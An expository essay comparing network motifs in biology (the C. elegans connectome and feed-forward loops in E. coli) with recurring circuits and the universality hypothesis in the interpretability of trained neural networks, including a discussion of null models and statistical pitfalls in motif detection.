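# Network motifs and canonical neural computations as models for explaining learned circuits

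## Recurring patterns and the kind of explanation they invite

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, which a training procedure sets rather than a programmer. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that tries to work out what the numbers in a trained network compute. Researchers often describe their findings as *circuits*, small groups of connected components that together carry out an identifiable operation. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020), from a group at OpenAI, set out this programme for networks that classify images. It reported the same few low-level detectors in networks of several different designs, and in networks trained on a different set of images. Researchers have since reported similar repetition in language models. The circuits formed during training rather than by design, and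 each network was trained separately.

Even a complete description of a circuit does not explain why the circuit recurs. A researcher can trace every connection in one network and correctly predict what will break when a part is removed, yet not know whether the next network will contain the same circuit. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin et al., 2026) argues that interpretability as a field has mostly described what mechanisms networks learn and has done much less to explain how and why they form.

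*Book Review*, an online review of Uri Alon's textbook on biological circuits, opens with an engineer who refused to analyse a circuit that a computer had evolved, because no one had designed it for humans to understand. The reviewer used to think the same about cells and neural networks, but gave up that view partly because of Alon's book. Alon claims that evolution makes random changes yet repeatedly produces the same limited set of circuit elements. The reviewer takes this to be because only a few designs can do certain jobs reliably inside a noisy cell.

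Systems biologists use the term *network motif* for a small wiring pattern that occurs significantly more often than in a stated set of randomized networks. One example is the feed-forward loop, in which one gene acts on another both directly and through a third. Neuroscientists use the related term *canonical neural computation* for an operation that many brain areas and species appear to perform, such as divisive normalization, where the summed activity of a pool of neurons scales down each neuron's response. Researchers in both fields try to explain why these patterns and operations recur by what they do. It isn't obvious that this kind of explanation carries over to trained networks, because training adjusts a single network step by step, with no population of competitors and no offspring.

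### What a trained network consists of

The adjustable numbers are the network's *weights*, and the *architecture* is the fixed plan of operations that uses them. Training also needs a *loss*, a single number that measures how badly the network does on its training data. For a language model, the loss is high when the model gives a low probability to the *token* (a word or piece of a word) that comes next.

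*Gradient descent* lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the procedure works out, for every weight, how steeply the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly, and then moves the weight the other way:

new weight = old weight − η × slope of the loss

Here η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Suppose there is only one weight, *w*, and the loss is (*w* − 1)². At *w* = 3 the loss and the slope are both 4. With η = 0.1, one step takes *w* to 2.6 and the loss to 2.56, and further steps bring *w* closer to 1. A large model applies the same rule to billions of weights at once, and its loss has many low points, so the starting point can affect which one training reaches. The *random seed* fixes the random starting weights and usually also the order of the training examples. Comparing runs that differ only in their seed can therefore show how much the result depends on these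 random choices.

Most current language models are *transformers*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a long survey of interpretability research, describes their parts. Each token position has its own list of numbers, the *residual stream*, which runs through the whole model. A transformer *layer* consists of an attention module and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Each computes something from the stream and adds the result back. Apart from some rescaling, the stream at any depth is therefore the token's initial representation plus everything the layers have added so far. This makes it easier to study what one component contributed.

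An attention module contains several *attention heads* working in parallel, and the heads are what move information from one position to another. A head computes three short lists of numbers for every position: a query, a key and a value. It scores the match between the current position's query and the key at each position it can draw on, converts the scores into attention weights, and adds a mixture of the values, in those proportions, to the current position's stream. (Attention weights are computed afresh for each input. They are not the trained weights described above.)

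The conversion from scores to attention weights is the *softmax* function. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the total. Take three positions with scores 2, 1 and 0:

| Score | *e* to that power | Divided by the total, 11.107 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 7.389 | 0.665 |
| 1 | 2.718 | 0.245 |
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.090 |

The three weights sum to 1 whatever the scores, so an ordinary head always has to attend to something. If all three scores were −10, meaning that nothing matched well, each position would still get a third of the attention.

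Researchers often use *ablation*, which means removing a component's contribution, for instance by replacing its output with zero or with its average value, and measuring how the model's behaviour changes. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) ablated parts of small networks that had learned an algebraic task. Removing the parts they had identified as essential destroyed performance, while removing the parts they had classed as noise did no harm and often improved it. An ablation like this is good evidence that a network uses a component, but it gives no evidence about why training produced that component instead of another that would have worked.

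### The universality hypothesis

Interpretability researchers use the word *feature* for a property of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in an image. The *universality hypothesis* is that networks trained separately on similar data and tasks form similar features and circuits. In its weak form, the networks share only the algorithm, while in its strong form they share the details too.

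When Olah and colleagues proposed the universality hypothesis, they called their own evidence anecdotal. They said that if the hypothesis held in the strongest sense, researchers could compile something like a periodic table of visual features and use it on every new model. If it was mostly false, researchers would have to pick a handful of important models and hope that these stopped changing every year. The evidence since then leans toward the weak form. Chughtai and colleagues found that their small networks consistently learned one general algorithm, but the components that carried it out varied from seed to seed. Barez and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about the field as a whole. They find support for the weak form in recurring attention patterns, features and circuits, but less support for the strong form, which rests mainly on similarity measures that recent studies have found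 to be fragile.

Part of the trouble is that "similar" can mean several things. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a preprint on a very small transformer and a modest language model, argues that the hypothesis lacks an operational specification and proposes one. Two networks have learned the same features if some rotation of one network's internal coordinates aligns its feature directions with the other's. Under this definition, networks trained from different seeds can represent almost exactly the same features even when a weight-by-weight comparison shows no match. The definition seems sensible, though it settles the question more for features than for circuits.

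### Wiring, algorithm, function

At least three different things can recur, and they come apart more easily than one might expect.

A *wiring pattern* is which parts connect to which, and perhaps the sign of each connection. An *algorithm* is the series of steps that leads from input to output, whatever parts carry it out. A *function* here is what the result contributes to the larger system, such as helping a cell survive or lowering a loss. Alphabetizing a list of names, for example, is a function. Many known algorithms do this, and any of them could run on transistors or, more slowly, on relays.

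The same wiring can also perform different computations. Suppose a unit has two inputs, each 0 or 1, and switches on when their sum reaches a threshold. It computes OR if the threshold is 1 and AND if the threshold is 2, with the same wiring diagram in both cases. So counting wiring patterns doesn't, on its own, establish that a pattern performs the same computation everywhere it appears. Finding the same computation in two networks doesn't establish that they share wiring either. An *induction head*, for example, is an attention head that finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and raises the probability of whatever followed it. Researchers identify such heads by that behaviour, so finding one in each of two models doesn't show whether the underlying weights are alike. The word "motif" also has more than one meaning. Olah and colleagues borrowed it from systems biology for abstract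 patterns of organisation that they kept seeing in vision networks, a looser usage than the statistical one.

In practice, researchers can also disagree about what the circuit is in a single network. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) compares two standard methods for scoring how much each component matters to a task. For the same model and task, the two methods' circuits had a Jaccard index (the shared components as a fraction of all components in either circuit) of only 0.23, and 0.16 when compared at the level of single neurons. The circuits that one of these methods found for two different tasks overlapped more, with an index of 0.56. To claim that a circuit recurs across networks, researchers therefore need to use the same method on each one, and even then some of the agreement may come from the method.

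### Theories of the middle range

Once researchers have established which patterns recur, they still have to decide what would count as explaining them. Sociologists argued about a similar problem in the mid-twentieth century, when their field had many particular findings and several rival theories of all society. Merton (1949), in *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range*, recommended working between the two. (The chapter's current text is from the 1968 edition of his book, so it can draw on research from the 1960s.) A middle-range theory deals with a limited class of phenomena. It is more general than a careful description of one case but close enough to observation to be tested.

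One of Merton's examples is the theory of relative deprivation, which holds that people judge their own situation by comparing it with that of others. Contrary to common sense, the theory predicts that families in the area worst hit by a disaster may feel less deprived than families elsewhere with smaller losses, because they can see others who are even worse off. Research on disasters supported this. The sense of being better off than others rose with actual loss, and fell only in the group that had lost the most. Merton expects the opposite where few people are hurt, and all to much the same extent, because they have no one worse off to compare themselves with and so each loss feels great.

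That small theory does what a theory of learned circuits would have to do. It has a stated scope (people who can see how others have fared), gives a reason for the pattern, and identifies conditions under which the pattern should be absent. The last of these may be the most demanding requirement. Merton applies it again in his other main example, the conflicting expectations that other people attach to a single social position. He asks which social mechanisms reduce the conflict and why such mechanisms fail to emerge in some societies. For a learned circuit, the equivalent would be a prediction, made before anyone runs the experiment, that the circuit will not appear if a given architecture is trained on data without property P.

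Merton distinguishes theories from empirical generalizations, which he defines as isolated statements that summarize an observed regularity. By that standard, the universality hypothesis is an empirical generalization. It may well be true, but a theory would still need to explain why.

At the other end of the range, Simon and colleagues argue that a general theory of deep learning is emerging, which they call *learning mechanics*. They expect it to be a mathematical account of training, concerned chiefly with coarse aggregate quantities. They compare it to physics and interpretability to biology, and they concede that it would be too low-level to settle questions of meaning on its own. There does seem to be a gap between aggregate laws and explanations of single circuits, but it is much less certain that theories of particular kinds of circuit can fill it. Merton himself worried that researchers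 would pile up special theories without making them consistent with one another, and a collection of one-off explanations for one-off circuits would be open to the same complaint.

### Four answers to "why this circuit?"

When someone does give a reason for a circuit, it is usually one of four types, which lead to different predictions about when the circuit should disappear.

| Answer | What it claims | What should make the circuit disappear |
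| --- | --- | --- |
| The task and data demand it | No network can do well on these data without it | Data that lack the relevant structure |
| It is optimal under a cost | Other circuits would work but would cost more | A different cost or constraint |
| The architecture or training method produces it | It follows from how the network is built or trained, useful or not | A different design or training method, with the same data |
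| It is an accident | One run happened to end up there | A different random seed |

The most natural explanation to start with is the task and the data. Simon and colleagues cite recent evidence that similar representations may ultimately come from structure that different datasets share. For example, word frequencies follow roughly the same mathematical law in many languages.

Explaining a circuit by its optimality is a stronger claim, because it means that other circuits could do the job but this one does it most efficiently. Almost any circuit is optimal by some measure, so the measure has to be stated independently of the circuit it is meant to explain. Showing that a solution is optimal also doesn't show that training reaches it. Simon and colleagues mention mathematical results in which networks must have matching representations if they reach the best possible value of their objective,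 given certain assumptions about how the data arose. It is far from certain that a real model reaches that value.

The architecture or the training method can also produce similarity that has nothing to do with usefulness. For *deep linear networks*, a simplified kind that theorists can analyse exactly, there is a proof that representations converge because of a bias built into the training procedure. One way to check such explanations is to examine networks before training. *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) scored how widely each dimension of a model's representation recurs in the others, using 162 trained vision models. Trained models averaged 0.196, compared with 0.030 for random noise and 0.031 for a representation built directly from image pixels, so the shared structure was not simply present in the input. Trained and untrained networks also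 differed significantly. Learning evidently matters, but the comparison can't separate the effects of the data from those of the training method, since an untrained network has had neither.

Accident is the easiest of the four to rule out. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) tracks one simple type of attention head, which attends to the previous token, through several training runs of a small language model. These heads appeared in every seed at roughly the same stage of training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports more mixed results. Models trained from four seeds had strikingly similar large-scale structure, but also smaller differences whose source the researchers did not know.

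But agreement across seeds rules out only accident. Runs that differ only in their seed share the same data, loss, architecture and training method, so each of the other three answers predicts the agreement equally well. To choose among them, researchers have to change one of these and hold the rest fixed, which takes more work and happens less often.

Different aspects of a circuit can also have different explanations. The task might determine the function, the architecture the algorithm, and the random seed which components carry it out. The small algebra networks of Chughtai and colleagues seem to fit this pattern at least partly, since their algorithm is constant but their parts are arbitrary. An argument that a circuit is optimal may therefore hold for its algorithm but not for its wiring.

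## Counting wiring patterns in the worm's nervous system: which random network is the right comparison?

A claim that a wiring pattern recurs starts with a count, but the count means little without something to compare it with. Much of the argument over the right comparison has concerned the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has only 302 neurons and was the first animal whose nervous system researchers mapped completely, neuron by neuron.

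In *Network Motifs* (2002), Milo and colleagues introduced the method that most later studies follow. They represented each system as a directed graph, a set of nodes joined by arrows. In the worm, the nodes are neurons and the arrows are synaptic connections. In the bacterium *Escherichia coli*, the nodes are genes, and arrows run from each gene that encodes a transcription factor (a protein that controls how fast other genes are read) to the genes that factor regulates. They did the same for yeast genes, food webs, electronic chips and part of the World Wide Web.

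### Shuffling the arrows

The program first lists every connected set of three nodes and sorts the sets into 13 possible patterns by the arrows among them. One pattern is the feed-forward loop, in which X points to Z both directly and through Y. Another is the three-node feedback loop, in which the arrows run in a circle.

The program then builds random networks for comparison. It starts from the real network, picks two arrows at random, say A→B and C→D, and swaps their targets to get A→D and C→B. If one of the new arrows already exists, the program skips the swap. After many swaps the wiring is thoroughly mixed, but every node still has its original *in-degree* and *out-degree*, the numbers of arrows it receives and sends.

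The shuffling keeps the degrees fixed to account for hubs. A gene that regulates fifty others will take part in many triangles just because it has so many arrows, so triangles would seem unusually common in a comparison with random networks that lacked such hubs. The *Supplementary Web material* to the paper describes two further restrictions. For three-node patterns, the shuffling also preserves each node's number of mutual connections (pairs of nodes that point to each other). For four-node patterns, the shuffled networks must match the real one's counts of all 13 three-node patterns, so that a larger pattern can't score highly only because it contains a common three-node pattern.

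Finally, the program counts the patterns again in 1,000 shuffled networks and computes a Z-score for each pattern:

Z = (observed count − mean count in the shuffled networks) / standard deviation of the shuffled counts

The counts for the feed-forward loop were:

| Network | Nodes | Arrows | Observed loops | Loops in shuffled networks | Published Z |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *E. coli* genes | 424 | 519 | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
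| *C. elegans* neurons | 252 | 509 | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |

This gives (40 − 7)/3 = 11 for *E. coli* and (125 − 90)/10 = 3.5 for the worm. The published scores differ slightly because the counts in the table are rounded.

The two networks have almost the same surplus of loops, 33 and 35, but the bacterium has nearly six times as many loops as expected by chance, while the worm has only about 1.4 times as many. The worm also has two four-node motifs that stand out more than the loops. In the *bi-fan* (Z = 5.3), two nodes each point to the same two targets. In the *bi-parallel* (Z = 20), one node points to two others, which both point to a fourth.

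Z-scores from different networks are hard to compare because they depend on network size. Milo and colleagues' data include three multiplier chips with 122, 252 and 512 nodes, which contain 10, 20 and 40 three-node feedback loops. The shuffled versions average about one loop each, so the Z-scores are 9, 18 and 38. The number of loops per node hardly changes, but the Z-score roughly doubles from each chip to the next.

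A pattern counted as a motif if fewer than 1 in 100 shuffled networks contained at least as many copies as the real one, it occurred at least four times with entirely separate nodes, and its count exceeded the random average by more than 10%. The feed-forward loop and the bi-fan met these criteria in both the gene networks and the worm, but the feed-forward loop was rarer in food webs than expected by chance. Milo and colleagues suggested that gene networks and nervous systems share motifs because both carry information from sensors to effectors, whereas food webs carry energy. They also proposed that the feed-forward loop might filter out brief input signals.

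### A random grid with the same motifs

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues (2004), in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*, argued that a wiring pattern can be more common in the worm than in shuffled networks without having been favoured by selection. Neurons close together are more likely to connect than neurons at opposite ends of the worm. Shuffling ignores position, so it destroys this local clustering.

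Triangles become more common when nearby neurons are more likely to connect. If X connects to Y and Y connects to Z, X and Z are probably both near Y, so they are fairly near each other and more likely to connect too. To show the effect, Artzy-Randrup and colleagues placed 900 nodes on a 30 by 30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance along a bell curve. No rule in this toy network favoured any pattern. But when they compared it with 2,000 shuffled versions, the worm's three motifs (the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel) all had Z-scores above 2, high enough to count as motifs by the usual test.

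They were somewhat surprised by how well the grid reproduced the over- and under-representation of all the three-node patterns, though they did not claim it was a realistic model of a worm. They concluded that the worm's motifs more likely came from its local clustering than from selection for what the motifs do. In 1986, long before the term "network motif" was in use, the researchers who mapped the worm's nervous system had suspected something similar.

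The second example from Artzy-Randrup and colleagues was *preferential attachment*, in which a network grows one node at a time and each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many connections. The feed-forward loop was always significantly over-represented when every arrow ran from the older node to the newer one, but significantly under-represented when the arrows pointed in random directions. A researcher who applied the standard reading to these networks, neither of which had evolved, would wrongly conclude that evolution had favoured the loop in the first case and opposed it in the second.

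The direction of the arrows helps explain the first result. When all arrows run from old to new, no path can return to its starting point, so feedback loops are impossible and every triangle must be a feed-forward loop.

### What geometry predicts

Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) published a *Response to comment on "network motifs"* on the same day. In *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks* (2005), two of them, Itzkovitz and Alon, calculated how many copies of each small pattern to expect in a spatial network whose nodes sit on a lattice and connect mainly to their neighbours.

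A rough version of the calculation explains why the grid behaved as it did. Take *N* nodes that each send out *k* arrows on average. If position doesn't matter, any particular arrow exists with probability *k*/*N*. There are about *N*³ ways to assign three nodes to the roles X, Y and Z, and a feed-forward loop needs three arrows, so the expected number of loops is

*N*³ × (*k*/*N*)³ = *k*³

With *k* = 2 that is 8 loops, whether the network has a thousand nodes or a million. If each node instead connects only within a neighbourhood of *M* nodes, there are still *N* choices for X, and about *k* each for Y and Z. Because Y and Z lie in the same neighbourhood, the chance of an arrow from Y to Z is roughly *k*/*M* instead of *k*/*N*. This gives about *Nk*³/*M* loops, up to a constant, which grows with the size of the network. In a large enough spatial network, almost any pattern with at least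 as many arrows as nodes will therefore look like a motif.

This is a substantial concession to Artzy-Randrup and colleagues, and it weakens a piece of the original evidence. Milo and colleagues had cut pieces of various sizes from the *E. coli* network. As the pieces got larger, the feed-forward loop's share of all three-node patterns stayed about constant in the real pieces but fell in the shuffled ones. A purely spatial network behaves the same way.

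Itzkovitz and Alon countered that geometry implies more specific predictions, which can be tested against the worm's wiring. If each arrow in a triangle is equally likely to point either way, there are eight equally likely arrangements. Two are feedback loops, in which the arrows run in a circle, and six are feed-forward loops. The ratio of feedback to feed-forward loops should therefore be 1:3, however many dimensions the space has and however quickly connections thin out with distance.

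That ratio does change if some nodes have far more outgoing arrows than others, so they also looked for pairs of four-node patterns whose nodes have identical degrees. They compared two versions of the worm's network, one with every synaptic connection and one with only "strong" connections, in which at least five synapses join the two neurons.

| Network | Feedback : feed-forward loops | Ratio for one degree-matched pair of four-node patterns |
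| --- | --- | --- |
| Spatial model, no preferred direction | 1 : 3 | 2 : 1 |
| Spatial model, all arrows run one way | 0 : 1 | 0.8 : 1 |
| Worm, all connections | 1 : 22 | 0.84 : 1 |
| Worm, strong connections only | 0 : 1 | 0.08 : 1 |

The worm's network clearly doesn't fit the model without a preferred direction. The full network looks quite like a spatial network in which most arrows run the same way, and Itzkovitz and Alon plausibly suggest that this is because information flows from sensory neurons, which are generally in the head, to motor neurons. But such a model can't explain the many mutual connections. It also fails for the strong network, where the degree-matched ratio is ten times too low. This failure is directly relevant to the dispute because the motifs that Milo and colleagues reported came from the strong network.

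Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that geometry alone doesn't produce the worm's motifs and that some optimization for function is also at work. The claim about geometry seems well supported, at least for the models they tried. But optimization doesn't follow from it, because a nervous system could have other structure that is neither spatial nor selected for its loops, such as patterns left by the way neurons grow and differentiate into types. Each better null model rules out one rival explanation, but an unknown number remain.

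### Trouble with the statistics

In *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology*, Fodor and colleagues (2020) challenged an assumption behind the dispute so far by arguing that the Z-score often doesn't measure what it is supposed to measure.

If researchers test all of the more than 1.5 million possible six-node patterns, about one will reach a probability of one in a million by chance. To distinguish real motifs from chance ones, they need to measure much smaller probabilities, and doing so directly could take ten billion shuffled networks. Researchers usually shuffle far fewer and convert the Z-score to a probability, which is valid only if the counts in the shuffled networks follow a bell-shaped normal distribution.

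Fodor and colleagues constructed networks in which the counts are far from normally distributed, some with several separate peaks. They also found strongly non-normal counts in the *E. coli* gene network. One published study they discuss, of fruit-fly proteins, had reported a Z-score of 2,011.9, which under a normal distribution implies a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷⁸⁹⁵⁹. But the real network is one of finitely many with the same degrees, so the true probability can't be smaller than one divided by their number. Fodor and colleagues estimate that no pattern in that network could have a probability below 10⁻²⁰⁵³⁸.

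The shuffling isn't always reliable. Itzkovitz, Milo and colleagues (2004), in *Reply to "Comment on 'Subgraphs in random networks'"*, argued that pairwise swaps sample random graphs more uniformly than the other common method. But when Fodor and colleagues ran the swapping procedure four times on the *E. coli* network, the estimated probability for one pattern ranged from 0.011, which would just miss the cut-off for a motif, to 10⁻²⁹, which would be overwhelming evidence for one.

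Another problem is that the counts of different patterns depend on each other. With the degrees fixed, a swap that creates a copy of one pattern may have to destroy a copy of another. In one family of networks that Fodor and colleagues analysed, an exact equation links the number of three-step paths to the numbers of three-node and four-node cycles. It is therefore a mistake to test each pattern separately, as if its count were independent of the others. Doing so can also give results that are hard to use, as in one study of human gene regulation where 12 of the 13 three-node patterns were classified as motifs.

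These criticisms weaken later, more ambitious motif searches more than the 2002 result. Milo and colleagues used the Z-score only as a rough guide. They judged significance by counting how many of their 1,000 shuffled networks contained a pattern at least as often as the real one, which doesn't require a normal distribution. They also tested only 13 three-node and 199 four-node patterns. But their test depends on how well the networks were shuffled, and they too tested one pattern at a time.

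### Testing all the patterns together

*Exponential random graph models*, which come from research on social networks, avoid one-at-a-time testing. The researcher writes down a probability for every possible network and fits it to the real one:

Pr(*X* = *x*) = (1/κ(θ)) × exp(Σ θ_A z_A(*x*))

Here *x* is a particular network and z_A(*x*) measures how much of some pattern A it contains. The weight θ_A sets how much that pattern raises or lowers the network's probability, and κ(θ) is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. If θ_A is zero, pattern A is about as common as the rest of the model predicts, and if θ_A is positive, it is more common. For example, if z_A counts feed-forward loops and θ_A is 0.7, an arrow that completes one extra loop has about twice the odds of existing (*e*^0.7 ≈ 2) as an otherwise identical arrow that completes none.

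All the weights are fitted together, so the weight for triangles already allows for hubs, chains and anything else in the model. Stivala and Lomi (2021), in *Testing biological network motif significance with exponential random graph models*, applied the method to the gene networks used by Milo and colleagues. For *E. coli*, the weight for feed-forward loops was 2.9 (95% confidence interval 0.8 to 5.0). For yeast, it was 2.3 (0.5 to 4.1). It stayed positive and significant in all the variants they fitted. The intervals are wide, but the feed-forward loop does seem to be over-represented in these two networks, even under a quite different kind of test.

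The same models also explain why feedback loops are almost absent from both gene networks. Stivala and Lomi simulated new networks from models that had no term for feedback loops, and those networks also contained few or none. The absence follows from network features that the models already include, so there is no need to suppose that evolution avoided feedback loops.

These models can also include facts about the nodes, as Artzy-Randrup and colleagues had asked. In a network of 11,517 human proteins, Stivala and Lomi added a term for whether two proteins occupy the same part of the cell. Proteins in the same place did interact more often, but the weight for triangles barely changed, from 1.701 to 1.690. Shared location therefore explains very little of the surplus of triangles in this network, although only 53% of the proteins had a recorded location.

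The method has not settled the question for the worm. Stivala and Lomi could not get a model with triangles to fit the wiring of the male worm, which has 579 nodes and 5,246 arrows. Models with plain triangle counts usually fail to fit, so researchers replace the counts with smoothed versions in which each extra triangle on the same arrow counts for less. This changes the original question slightly, because the smoothed models estimate how likely a two-step path is to gain a shortcut and reflect the number of complete loops only indirectly.

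Bénichou and colleagues (2023), in *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, instead looked for patterns that shorten the description of the network. Suppose that 120 of a network's arrows form 40 separate feed-forward loops. Listing those arrows takes 240 node names, two for each arrow. Defining the loop once and then listing the three nodes of each copy in order takes 120 names plus the definition. The method keeps a pattern only if it shortens the description by more than the length of the pattern's definition. It also compares patterns with each other and with simpler features, such as degrees, by how much they shorten the description.

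Bénichou and colleagues applied this to *connectomes* (maps of the connections in a nervous system or part of one) from several animals. They found sets of motifs in most of them, and these sets were highly similar across connectomes. They found no significant evidence for motifs in several of the smaller connectomes. A small network offers less to compress, so this could just as easily be due to too little data as to a lack of structure.

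### Excitation and inhibition

Everything so far treats all synapses alike, but real synapses either excite or inhibit the receiving neuron. A feed-forward loop with three excitatory connections will do something quite different from one with an inhibitory connection. In *Signed motif analysis of the Caenorhabditis elegans neuronal network*, Szilagyi, Gulyas and colleagues (2026) counted signed patterns using predicted signs for the worm's synapses. Their network has 297 neurons and 3,638 connections, of which 1,555 are excitatory, 553 inhibitory and 1,530 unknown. Once signs are included, the 13 three-node patterns become 710.

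Their null models keep the wiring fixed and randomize only the signs. This neatly avoids the argument about geometry, because every comparison network has the same local clustering as the real worm. But it also means the test can no longer show whether the worm has too many triangles, only whether its triangles have an unusual mixture of signs.

There are at least two ways to randomize the signs. In their main method, Szilagyi and colleagues shuffled the neurotransmitters, the signalling chemicals that neurons release, among the neurons, then recalculated each sign from the receptors on the receiving cell. The alternative is to shuffle the signs directly among the connections. The team also counted patterns under two rules. An *induced* count classifies three neurons by all the connections among them, while a *partial* count also includes simpler patterns contained in denser ones.

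| Counting rule | Neurotransmitters shuffled | Signs shuffled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Induced | 38 over-represented, 9 under-represented | 147 over-represented, 148 under-represented |
| Partial | 49 over-represented, 8 under-represented | 179 over-represented, 194 under-represented |

(The paper's abstract gives 56 and 1 instead of 49 and 8.) With the second null model and partial counting, more than half of the 710 patterns are significant, probably partly because shuffling signs directly lets a neuron receive inhibition for which it has no receptors. The real worm will differ from such networks in hundreds of ways that have little to do with loops. The main method also has a weakness, because its networks vary widely in their ratio of excitation to inhibition and contain more unknown connections than the real network.

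Two patterns, which Szilagyi and colleagues label I2 and L2, were over-represented under the first null model and under-represented under the second, even though both tests used the same worm wiring and predicted signs. They find it reassuring that nearly every pattern that was significant under the first null model was also significant under the second, but a pattern can be significant because it is either over- or under-represented.

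The feed-forward loops also gave mixed results. Of the eight signed versions, three were over-represented: the coherent loop with three excitatory connections (Z = 3.09) and two incoherent loops (Z = 3.09 and 4.18). Because the signs are predictions, Szilagyi and colleagues then altered a random 10% of them, repeating this a thousand times, to test which results would hold despite errors. More than 80% of the over-represented patterns passed this test. The all-excitatory loop did not, and its count fell significantly. The researchers therefore advise against treating it as a core feature of the worm's wiring, although the paper's full title includes positive feed-forward loops.

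But I would not give that failure much weight, because the test seems harder for the all-excitatory loop to pass than for the others. If each sign flips with probability 0.1, all three signs stay unchanged in only 0.9³, or 73%, of the loops. Loops with mixed signs lose copies at the same rate but gain many from the common all-excitatory kind. The all-excitatory loop gains fewer, because excitatory connections outnumber inhibitory ones by almost three to one. Its count would probably drop somewhat even if every predicted sign were correct.

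### From a high count to a function

A significant count means that the real network differs from one particular set of random networks. In the worm, the neurons' degrees and mutual connections are not enough to account for the number of feed-forward loops, so that number is unlikely to be pure accident. But the count cannot distinguish loops that are useful from loops that merely follow from how the nervous system is laid out. Trained networks raise the same problem, since their layers rule out many connections before training begins.

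A high count also doesn't show that a pattern occurs throughout the network. Chen, Matejek and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic Tools for Understanding the Motif Structure of Networks*, describe a 15-node pattern that appears about 30,000 times in a network of yeast proteins, all within fewer than 30 proteins. Each copy includes three members of a group of 12 and four members of a densely connected group of nine. The three can be chosen in 220 ways and the four in 126, so a single structure produces 27,720 "copies". Feed-forward loops are spread much more widely. The set of nodes that their method found to contain 80% of the loops made up 61% of the network.

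A pattern with a low count may still be useful. Milo and colleagues pointed out that their method would miss any pattern that mattered to the organism but wasn't statistically common. A circuit that an animal needs only once would be one example. Even for over-represented patterns, Szilagyi and colleagues say that experiments still have to establish what each one does.

Artzy-Randrup and colleagues suggested that finding the same motif governing the same job, such as the control of a particular protein, in many different organisms would be stronger evidence for selection than a motif's frequency within a single network. They also acknowledged that the search for motifs had prompted theoretical and experimental work showing that some of them are useful for processing information.

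## The feed-forward loop in bacteria: what it does and whether selection favoured it

Milo and colleagues suggested that the feed-forward loop filters out brief signals in a cell and that evolution kept it for this reason. Experiments support the first claim quite well, but the second is much harder to test because no one observed the loops evolving.

### A delay in one direction

In one type of coherent loop, all three interactions are activating. A signal, such as a change in nutrients, quickly switches on the transcription factor X, which activates the gene for a second transcription factor, Y. The third gene, Z, has an *AND gate*, meaning the cell transcribes it only when X is active and there is enough Y.

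While X is active, the cell makes Y at a constant rate β. It also loses Y, through breakdown and growth, at a rate proportional to the amount present:

dY/dt = β − aY

If there is no Y at the start, its level after time t is

Y(t) = Yst(1 − e^(−at))

where Yst = β/a is the level at which production and loss balance. Z switches on when Y reaches a threshold K. Setting Y(T) = K and solving gives the delay:

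T = (1/a) ln[1/(1 − K/Yst)]

Suppose Y has a half-life of 30 minutes, so a = ln 2/30, and K is half of Yst. Then T is 30 minutes. A 20-minute pulse raises Y to only 37% of its steady level, so Z production never starts, while a 45-minute pulse gives 15 minutes of Z production. When the signal ends, X becomes inactive and Z production stops at once, however much Y is left. Alon's group called this a *sign-sensitive delay*, because the loop delays switching on but not switching off.

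The delay depends heavily on the threshold. It would be about 12 minutes if K were a quarter of Yst and 100 minutes if K were nine-tenths of it. The delay also depends on recent input. If a second 20-minute pulse begins 10 minutes after the first ends, Y starts from 29% of its steady level and reaches the threshold 15 minutes later, so Z turns on during the second pulse although it stayed off during the first.

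The threshold isn't constant in a living cell either, because many transcription factors become more or less active when a small molecule binds to them. *The Dynamics of Inducible Genetic Circuits* (Yang, Rousseau and colleagues, 2026) accounts for this by dividing a transcription factor's binding constant by the fraction of its molecules that are active. If only 80% of Y were active in the example above, the effective threshold would rise to 62.5% of Yst and the delay to 42 minutes. If only half were active, Z would never switch on.

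### Other gates and other signs

With an *OR gate*, either X or Y is enough to activate Z. Z switches on immediately when the signal starts and stays on after it ends until Y falls below K, which takes 30 minutes with the same numbers. The loop therefore bridges short gaps in a signal instead of ignoring short pulses, even though the wiring is identical.

In one type of incoherent loop, X activates both Y and Z, but Y represses Z. Z production starts at full speed and drops once enough Y has built up. If Y shuts Z off completely, the loop produces a pulse of Z even though the signal continues. *Design and evaluation of an incoherent feed-forward loop for an arsenic biosensor* reports that this type makes up about a third of the feed-forward loops identified in *E. coli* and yeast.

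If Y only partially represses Z, Z reaches its final level sooner than it would without the loop. Suppose Z also has a half-life of 30 minutes, and Y halves Z's production after 30 minutes. By then Z has reached half the level that full production would eventually give, which is the level that the halved production can maintain. Z therefore reaches its final level after 30 minutes, while a gene without the loop, producing at the lower rate throughout, would be only halfway there.

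### Measurements in living bacteria

Shmoolik Mangan, Alon Zaslaver and Uri Alon tested the AND-gate prediction in 2003 on the genes that *E. coli* uses to digest the sugar arabinose. *Structurally robust biological networks* (Blanchini and Franco, 2011) describes this system. X is the protein CRP, which becomes active when the cell runs short of glucose and produces the signalling molecule cAMP. Y is AraC, which represses the digestion genes until it binds arabinose and then activates them. CRP raises the production of AraC and also acts on the digestion genes directly.

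The experimenters supplied cAMP in steps and followed the genes' activity with a fluorescent protein. The arabinose genes switched on about 20 minutes later than the lactose genes, which CRP controls without such a loop. When the researchers removed the cAMP, there was no comparable delay. (Cells make a fair amount of AraC even without CRP. In the simple model this shortens the delay. If Y begins at a quarter of its steady level, the 30 minutes in the first example become about 18.)

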